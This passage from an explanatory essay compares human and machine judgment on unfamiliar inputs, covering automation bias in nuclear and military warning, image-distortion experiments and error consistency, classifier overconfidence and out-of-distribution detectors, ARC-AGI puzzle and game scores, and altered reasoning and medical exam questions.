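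More recently, researchers at Wharton, a business school, found a similar pattern among people using language models, who spent less and less time checking the results or applying their own judgment (Defense One, 2026). The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". The same article quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the gut feeling they need to spot rare exceptions. But gut feeling misled the crew of the Vincennes, so a rule favouring intuition over machine output would have helped in 1983 but would not have saved the airliner.

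### What promises of human control cover

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out the dangerous step of giving a machine authority to launch. It is a political statement without inspections, so neither side can verify the other's compliance, but neither government has an obvious reason to give a machine that authority.

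But the promise applies only to the decision, and Petrov's job was to tell the people making it whether an attack was under way. A state could replace every officer in his position with software and still keep the promise as worded, as long as a person gave the final order. That person might have a few minutes and a single assessment to go on.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, committing the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions about nuclear use. That wording would cover someone in Petrov's role. But the review did not specify how much the person must know or how long they must have to think, so a tired officer who approves whatever appears on the screen would satisfy it. Kania had complained in 2018 that the US military had no full, formal definition of "in the loop" or of the "appropriate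 levels" of human judgment that its policy on autonomous weapons required.

The ship incident shows how little the phrase guarantees. These commitments did not apply because no nuclear weapon was involved, but nobody would have broken them if they had applied. An analyst asked the question and sent out the report, commanders prepared the operation, and no machine ever had authority to use force. Keating cites a worse case from Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected people as targets and made errors in as many as 10% of cases.

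Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The events above suggest some possible safeguards. Intelligence reports could mark every claim that came from an AI system and attach the original documents, so that a commander could read the manifest before sending aircraft. Warning centres could require confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, because the same sunlight can trigger a false alarm in two satellites of the same design. Displays could show directly whether an aircraft is climbing, so that a frightened sailor doesn't have to work it out. Officers could rehearse with false alarms of many sizes, so that they don't learn to trust a warning merely because it shows 250 missiles.

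## Recognising distorted and unusual images

Nobody can repeat Petrov's night with a neural network in his place, but psychologists can show a person and a classifier the same distorted photograph of a boat and record whether each still picks "boat". These experiments are the most direct comparison of people and machines on unfamiliar inputs, and psychologists have collected tens of thousands of human answers from them. Participants had only a small bonus at stake, so the results can't be used to test the claim about emotion.

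### Texture and shape

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same pictures to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. CNNs build up their answers from small patches of an image.

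When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape's 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and ranged from 17% to 43% for the other three networks.

Texture was a shortcut for the networks, like the grass behind the cows. It is nearly enough to label ImageNet photographs, so training did little to make the networks learn shapes. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted one. The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It also handled almost every distortion they tried, except blurring, better than the ordinary version did, though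 it had been trained on none of them.

This supports the claim that learned systems respond to likeness, but it also shows that the training data can change which likeness they respond to. It is weaker evidence that people did better because they understood the pictures. After each picture, the researchers flashed a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, which left no time to reason about whether a cat could have elephant skin. People seem to have been recognising patterns too, using a cue that stays the same when the surface changes. Texture was also not strictly a wrong answer, since the researchers had told participants that there was no right one.

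### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Two observers can each be right about 80% of the pictures and fail on completely different ones. To measure the overlap, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a quantity they call error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is what chance alone would produce, given their accuracies p₁ and p₂:

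expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If both observers are 80% accurate, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84% of the pictures, κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The table gives other values for the same two observers.

| κ | Observed agreement | Both wrong, per 100 pictures | Only one wrong, per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
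| 0.5 | 84% | 12 | 16 |
| 0 | 68% | 4 | 32 |
| −0.25 | 60% | 0 | 40 |

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. A network modelled on the primate visual system agreed with people no better, at 0.066. The networks agreed closely with each other, however, and two with different designs reached 0.793 in one comparison, far above the average for pairs of people.

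A value near zero is good evidence that two observers work differently, but a high value is weaker evidence that they work the same way, because different methods can give the same output. For example, two sorting programs can put a list in the same order by different steps.

### Larger training sets and new distortions

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred photographs and photographs with added noise. The people gave 85,120 answers in total. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. More training data made the biggest difference, and the data-rich models had learned from 14 million to 940 million images. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have done better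 with more time.

The models' errors changed less than their accuracy. On the 12 image sets where models were more accurate than people, the more robust models' errors were no more humanlike than those of the others. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, the more accurate models' errors were more humanlike.

Training data also influenced a network's errors more than its design did. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between two different networks both trained on ImageNet. It was only 0.10 between two networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on the repainted ones.

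Large training sets complicate these tests because an unusual picture may not be new to the model. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy and blurred pictures in LAION, a huge collection that developers gather from the web. A good score on blurred photographs may therefore mean only that the model was trained on blurred pictures. Li and colleagues invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated photographs or drawing it in bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models, two chatbots and 19 students, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. These are accuracies across all strengths of distortion, and the best model differs from row to row.

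| Distortion | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small photographs | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Digital glitches | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Bent vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Pasted patches of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 63.4% | 98.6% |

Overall, the best model scored 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o, a chatbot model from 2024, scored 54.1%, and newer models may well do better.

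The machines coped with the distortions at least as well as people did, although the distortions were new to both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines fail on new inputs while people cope. However, at the highest strength, the pasted patches covered more than 90% of the object, yet some models could still name it, probably from what remained of the background. Using the background works when a boat is on water, but it would probably mislead a model when the boat is on a lorry.

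Unfamiliarity still reduced the models' accuracy. After Li and colleagues trained one model on the new distortions, its accuracy on the bent lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the images contained enough information to recognise most of the objects. The students had no comparable training, so nobody knows how far practice would have raised their scores.

### Ranking distortions by how hard people find them

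If a model makes humanlike errors on a blurred photograph and strange ones on a noisy one, the noisy photograph may simply have been harder. Blur and noise settings aren't on a common scale, and earlier studies often averaged results over all the settings. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) instead rank distortions by how far they lower human accuracy. They reanalyse 14 kinds of distortion from the 2021 human dataset, using 31 models.

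For each kind and strength of distortion, they convert a person's accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%. Their score is then:

Δ = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

A more negative score means people found the distortion harder. On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If a distortion lowered everyone's accuracy to 75%, the logit would be 1.10 and the score would be (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. At 50% accuracy, the score would be about −7.6.

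A statistical clustering method sorted the scores into four levels:

- **Reference:** undistorted pictures and very mild distortions.
- **Near:** distortions that lower human accuracy moderately.
- **Far:** severe distortions, under which people still recognise some objects.
- **Extreme:** distortions that reduce people to guessing.

Xu and colleagues leave the extreme level out when they rank the models, because comparing the errors of two observers who are both guessing reveals little. They compare errors using error consistency and misclassification agreement, both of which correct for chance. Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers chose the same wrong label for the pictures they both got wrong. If everyone mistakes a blurred cat for a dog, for example, misclassification agreement will be high.

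At the near level, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often chose the same wrong label. At the far level, their errors varied more from person to person. A model cannot be expected to match people more closely than they match each other, so Xu and colleagues divide each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people. A score of 1 would mean the model's errors resembled a person's as closely as another person's did.

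On average, no model came close to 1. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, were among the most humanlike at both levels. At the near level, CNNs made more humanlike errors than vision transformers, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of a picture to one another. At the far level the order reversed, and the CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blurring and random noise. (The paper's introduction has these two families the wrong way round, but the reported measurements and the abstract agree.)

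So a developer who checked a CNN on mildly degraded pictures could conclude that it fails much as people do, and be badly wrong about severely degraded ones. High accuracy doesn't show that a model makes humanlike errors either. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the other models at the near level, but their errors there were the least humanlike.

None of the 31 models tested matched people, but they did not include any current chatbot that accepts images. Only four people saw each condition, so the human baseline is rough. The differences between model families may come partly from training data, since the vision-language models learned from far more pictures than the CNNs. Xu and colleagues say it is unclear how much training contributes, but the earlier finding about line drawings suggests it could be a lot.

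### Why a classifier can be confident about something it has never met

ResNet-50 classified the picture of the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. It gave 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, which left roughly 0.1% for everything else, including every breed of cat.

The percentages come from a formula called softmax. The network gives each category k a score sₖ, and softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

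pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If a clear photograph scores 8, 3 and 2 for three categories, the top category gets about 99%. If a strange picture fits every category badly and scores −10, −15 and −16, the top category still gets about 99%, because the gaps are the same. Standard classifiers have no option for "none of these", so all of the probability goes to the categories they were trained on.

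For many networks the problem gets worse with distance from the training data. They are built from linear pieces, so once an input has moved far enough in one direction, every score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising score and the others then keeps growing. With two categories, a gap of 2 means 88% confidence and a gap of 10 means more than 99.99%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that networks of this type can be made to give almost 100% confidence this way. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data, but nothing in ordinary training makes confidence fall as inputs become stranger.

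A classifier is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 95% confidence, about 95% are right. Developers often improve calibration by dividing the scores by a single number, which they choose using held-out examples. But those examples come from the training distribution. If the background-only classifier of cows and camels always reported 95% confidence, it would be calibrated in training but right only half the time with random backgrounds. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict calibration on shifted data, and that calibration usually got worse as the shift grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped more than most of the alternatives they tried.

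The picture experiments provide little evidence on whether people are better calibrated. Participants had to choose one of 16 categories and guess if unsure, so the results don't show whether they knew when they were guessing.

### How well detectors flag unfamiliar inputs

One response is to add an out-of-distribution detector, a separate check that scores how strange an input is and passes strange ones to a person. The simplest kind, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, flags a picture when the classifier's top percentage is low. It would miss the strange picture in the three-category example, where the top percentage was 99%. A detector that uses the raw scores would catch it, because −10 is far below the usual 8. Other detectors use the network's internal description of each picture to measure how far an input lies from the training examples.

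Another approach is to run several networks and flag the inputs on which they disagree. This can miss errors that the networks share, and error consistency between networks is high. If all of them learned the same texture shortcut from the same photographs, they may all output "elephant", and their agreement would be mistaken for evidence that the label is correct.

Researchers often score detectors by how likely they are to rate a randomly chosen strange picture as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. In the 2023 version of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, the best add-on detectors for a standard ImageNet network scored about 95% when the strange pictures were very unlike the training data. The best scores were just under 80% when the pictures resembled the training data but showed categories the network had not learned. The network was already old then,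 so detectors built on newer models may do better. The lower scores are still discouraging for safety, because a person might also miss a dangerous input that closely resembles a harmless one.

False alarms also limit detectors. Suppose a detector catches 95% of strange inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is strange. About 98% of its alarms would be false, and an operator might soon stop checking them carefully.

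How unfamiliar an image is also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will get it wrong. The checkerboard of light and dark was new to the models, but the best of them recognised 98.6% of the objects, so most alarms about those images would be unnecessary. A detector trained on many images of cows and of sand may not flag a cow on sand, which the background-only classifier would get wrong.

A system could also discount a picture if it recognised what was wrong with it. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can name which of 27 types of distortion a picture has. On pictures that noise-removal software had smoothed too much, the majority answer of three people was right 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. People were not better on every type, and got only 25.0% right when the colours were too strong. The human test used only 256 pictures across all the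 types, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that people and models notice different kinds of damage.

### What different errors mean in an emergency

Suppose a person and a machine both look for threats in degraded images, and each is right 80% of the time. If their error consistency is 0.068, the figure for people and ResNet-50, both will be wrong about 5 images in every 100. Two equally accurate people with an error consistency of 0.331 would both be wrong about 9. Replacing the second person with the machine would therefore nearly halve the number of images that both observers get wrong.

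The drawback is that the person and the machine disagree more often, on about 30 images in 100 instead of 21. A disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which, so the gain depends on having a third source and enough time to consult it. It also depends on the person judging the image before seeing the machine's answer, because automation bias can lead the person to accept the machine's errors.

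The same low figure makes the machine's mistakes hard to foresee. When one of two 80% accurate observers gets an image wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong is 0.2 + 0.8κ. For another person this is about 46%, so someone who finds an image confusing has good reason to expect that a colleague will struggle with it. For the machine it is about 25%, barely above its ordinary error rate of 20%. An operator who trusts the machine on images that look easy to a person, and doubts it on images that look hard, will often be trusting and doubting it in the wrong places. (This is an inference from the pattern of errors. These experiments did not ask people to predict when a machine would fail.)

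Xu and colleagues argue that models with humanlike errors would be more predictable and easier to trust. That is true when a machine works alone and a person supervises it, stepping in when trouble seems likely. But when the machine gives a second opinion, different errors are better. The table of κ values shows that a machine that fails on the same pictures as people is a worse check on them, so a designer has to decide which job the machine is for.

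Operators can also learn a machine's tendencies. Someone who knew that ResNet-50 relied on texture would doubt its answer for anything with an unusual surface, much as Petrov doubted a program whose weaknesses he knew. This takes experience of the machine's failures, which few operators will have when the situation is new.

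## Puzzles built to be new

Blurred and noisy photographs are common on the web, so a model that handles them well may have trained on similar ones. Puzzle designers try to avoid this by inventing every problem from scratch and keeping the scored ones secret. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and that his ARC Prize Foundation now runs.

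### Grid puzzles with rules of their own

In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style:

- **Example 1:** the input has a blue square of four cells and a red pair. Only the blue square remains in the output.
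- **Example 2:** the input has a green bar of three cells and a single blue cell. Only the green bar remains.
- **Example 3:** the input has a red pair and three green cells that don't touch each other. Only the red pair remains.
- **New input:** a blue L of three cells and five yellow cells scattered one by one.

"Keep the blue shape" fits the first example but fails on the second. "Keep the colour that fills the most cells" fits the first two but fails on the third, where green fills three cells and red only two. "Keep the largest object" fits all three if touching cells of one colour count as a single object. The answer is therefore the blue L on an otherwise empty grid, even though yellow fills more cells.

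Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't get the answer by remembering other puzzles, and three examples are too few for the usual kind of training. The solver needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, whose puzzles each combine several rules.

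The puzzles stayed hard for AI for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved roughly 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That year a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each puzzle before answering it. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5% on the first version and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the second.

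The foundation gives much of the credit to reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It also suspects that training on similar puzzles helped. A developer can have a model write new grid puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The hidden puzzles are still secret after this training, but they are no longer very different from the training data.

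Its evidence for this is one detail in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt gave the model grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. So the model was clearly trained on ARC data. This is unsurprising, since many of the puzzles are public, and it doesn't show how much of the score came from that training.

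### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so a player has to experiment, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The models' instructions say only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

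The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". As a practical test of novelty, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The 110 hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work in different ways.

Scores depend on the number of moves. If a typical successful human needed h actions to finish a level and the model needed a, the model's score for the level is:

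S = (h / a)², with a cap slightly above 100%

A model that uses twice as many actions as the person on a level gets 25% for it, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only 1/15 of the total, so a model that finished that level with twice as many actions as the person and then got stuck would score 1.7%. A score of 0.50% could therefore come from finishing the easy first level of some games inefficiently and failing everything after that, rather than from solving one game in 200.

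The foundation's claim that people solve every game also needs qualifying. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, about ten for most games. The foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. On the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) solved the game completely. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The 100% figure for humans therefore means that somebody in a small group could finish each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

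### From under 1% to nearly 100% in six months

The table gives the main scores on hidden games. Its earliest figure, 0.50%, comes from the April version of the foundation's paper. The Decoder reported a lower best score at release, 0.37%.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official, as run in July |
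| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The later scores, like the 99.9%, were probably achieved with a provider adapter, because the same list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, close to its result with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 reached 100% with a provider adapter.

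Astra's two September scores came from running the same model on the same hidden games with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it grows too long.

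OpenAI had complained about this in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But ARC Prize's own September tests confirmed that the settings matter a great deal. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

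The 62.7% score can be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78%, but the widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9% mixes scores from two harnesses. The 99.9% is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, since the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves. According to ARC Prize, the adapter stores the model's own work and adds no information about the games. A low score in the Standard harness may therefore mean that a model takes poor notes, even if it can work out the rules.

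With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. This is good evidence of understanding in the sense used here. A player can't plan an efficient route through an unfamiliar level without predicting what its moves will do, and the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts. ARC Prize also watched Astra play with programming tools. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

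Astra probably relied partly on recognising familiar ingredients, such as walls and patrols, and combining them, as people who have played video games do. The result still contradicts the strong version of the claim about machines, that a learned system can't work out how an unfamiliar situation behaves.

### Whether practice makes the puzzles less new

Scores in the Standard harness rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in under two months. Either a general improvement or intensive practice on home-made games of the same type could explain this, and the published evidence doesn't separate the two.

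Narrow preparation doesn't seem to be enough. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Astra's 99.9% is an average over 55 hidden games, so it must have been able to play nearly all of them. If practice explains that score, the practice must have been broad enough to teach Astra something about exploring games in general. We would normally call that learning, and it doesn't seem fair to count it against a machine when the human testers had grown up handling objects and, in many cases, playing games.

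Skill at new grid puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at new games, however. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a model released in October, at 89.0% on the first version of the test and 61.3% on the second, but 2.82% on the games. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. Poor note-taking may account for some of the drop.

This matters for rare dangers, where practice is hard to get. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models work well when the underlying model knows enough about the subject and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. Puzzle games meet both conditions, since anyone can generate more of them and the game itself reports a win. Nuclear alarms meet neither very well, because few real cases exist and nobody can run a crisis a million times to see which judgments were correct. The paper dates from April, before any model did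 well on its games, but the two conditions are still a reasonable guide to where practice is available.

### Older tests that changed one thing

Before anyone built these games, researchers tested for memorised answers by changing one rule of a familiar task. Wu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. To add 46 and 37, a solver first adds 6 and 7. The result is one nine with four left over, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 84. A system that relies on ordinary base-10 addition will get 83. Other tasks swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops in chess, or used a version of the Python programming language that counts from one instead of zero.

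GPT-4 and other models at the time did clearly worse on the altered tasks, though often better than chance. They seem to have learned procedures that were partly general and partly tied to the usual version of each task. People would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, but most could work out the right answer with a pencil and enough time, which those models often failed to do.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Apple researchers, found a similar weakness. Adding a true but irrelevant remark to school maths problems, for example that some of the kiwis were smaller than average, reduced accuracy by up to 65%. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, by Shojaee and colleagues, tested early reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. Accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain size. The models also wrote shorter reasoning on the hardest versions, and giving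 them the solution method for one puzzle barely helped.

That puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a sudden collapse is what one would expect even from a solver with a steady, tiny error rate. If every move has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves:

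| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A person who understood the method perfectly would also be likely to make a mistake somewhere in 4,095 written moves.

Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained errors. Two of its points had substance. The models' answers had a length limit, and some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so Apple had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests. Given only solvable river crossings, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around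 eight discs, even when they could answer in stages, so the length limit wasn't the whole explanation.

One of Apple's results holds up against these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11. The Tower of Hanoi has many worked solutions online, while river crossings of that size are much rarer. This looks like a real effect of familiarity in a model from early 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which play long, unfamiliar games efficiently.

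### When people make the same mistakes

People can also get altered problems wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because neither Ali nor the painting has changed location. The scenarios covered 11 types of knowledge, and the researchers often changed a single word.

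People were right 71% of the time. They did better when the thing north of Ali was a city, although the geometry was the same. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get "colder", but fewer than 1% chose that answer when stew replaced the coffee. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so carelessness can't fully explain the errors.

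The types of question that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, fitted the human data best, and its correlation with people across question types was 0.89. The correlation was only 0.40 for the individual questions in a later set, in which the scenarios differed by one irrelevant object. The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Some responded mainly to content, such as "painting" or "mountain", and others to structure, such as "north of" or "south of". Switching off the content heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the structure heads had less effect.

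Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. Their evidence about models is fairly strong because they changed the mechanism and observed the result. For people, they have only answers, and different processes can produce similar answers.

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, found that people and language models can get similar scores in different ways. They gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and three language models from 2025. On 13 tasks, the scores of people and models were statistically indistinguishable. A classifier that used only the scores on those tasks could barely tell people from models, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When it used details of how each player went about the task,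 such as the order of clicks or the reaction to a loss, the average rose to 0.88. Three of the four researchers work for the company Proof of Human, so they have a commercial reason to find such differences. Some of the differences may also arise because the models worked from screenshots instead of watching continuously, but similar scores still don't show that people and models approached a task the same way.

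Random guessing on the stew problem would produce "colder" half the time, so a figure under 1% suggests that nearly everyone read the question in another way. People told that Ali turned on the stove may assume that the speaker mentioned it for a reason and that the stew is meant to be heated. That would be a sensible use of knowledge about cooking and conversation, but the two-choice format gave people no way to explain that assumption. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems contain some ambiguity, and that people who get the painting problem wrong can see their mistake when they reconsider it.

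The conclusion fits the strongest models least well. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human participants. Their answers resembled people's less because they avoided common human errors. The researchers suspect that these models are simply better at pattern matching, but they couldn't look inside them to check. Still, the study undermines treating one odd, content-dependent error as proof that a machine understands nothing, because nearly everyone who answered the stew question made that kind of error too.

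### What puzzles leave out

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be evidence only that a system can handle a mild kind of novelty. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The player also knows that a solution exists, unlike an officer looking at an ambiguous alarm.

The games involve no danger. Human testers who failed to solve one missed only a $5 bonus, so the games, like the picture experiments, can't test the claim about emotion.

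They involve hardly any time pressure either, whereas Petrov's missiles, if real, would have kept approaching while he thought. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. The score counts only moves, so a model could deliberate for an hour before each one without penalty.

Most importantly, a player can learn by making mistakes. Players naturally begin by trying a key to see what it does, and some games let them undo the move. Suppose each exploratory move had a 1% chance of ending the game for good. A player who made 50 of them would survive with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The foundation intends its move count to stand in for risk as well as effort, but the count treats all moves alike, while in an emergency a single action can matter more than everything before it. The captain of the Vincennes, for example,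 could not fire at the aircraft as a way of identifying it, because he could not undo the shot.

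## Medical questions in which the familiar answer is wrong

Doctors can't undo much of what they do to a patient, so they can't explore a puzzling case by trying things and have to judge it mostly from what they already know. Language models do very well on textbook medicine. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination.

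Those scores don't measure whether a model would notice that a patient only looks like the usual case. Several research groups have altered exam questions so that the usual association leads to a wrong answer. They are testing for the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method comes to mind and blocks a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in people in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jars. After learning a method that solved several puzzles, many people kept using it on puzzles that had a much simpler solution.

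### Taking away the right option

The simplest way to alter a medical question is to keep the patient description and change the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right answer for 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in their original and altered forms.

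| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The article's text and its table number GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini differently. The matching above follows the text, which agrees with Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* in giving ChatGPT a drop of 18 questions.)

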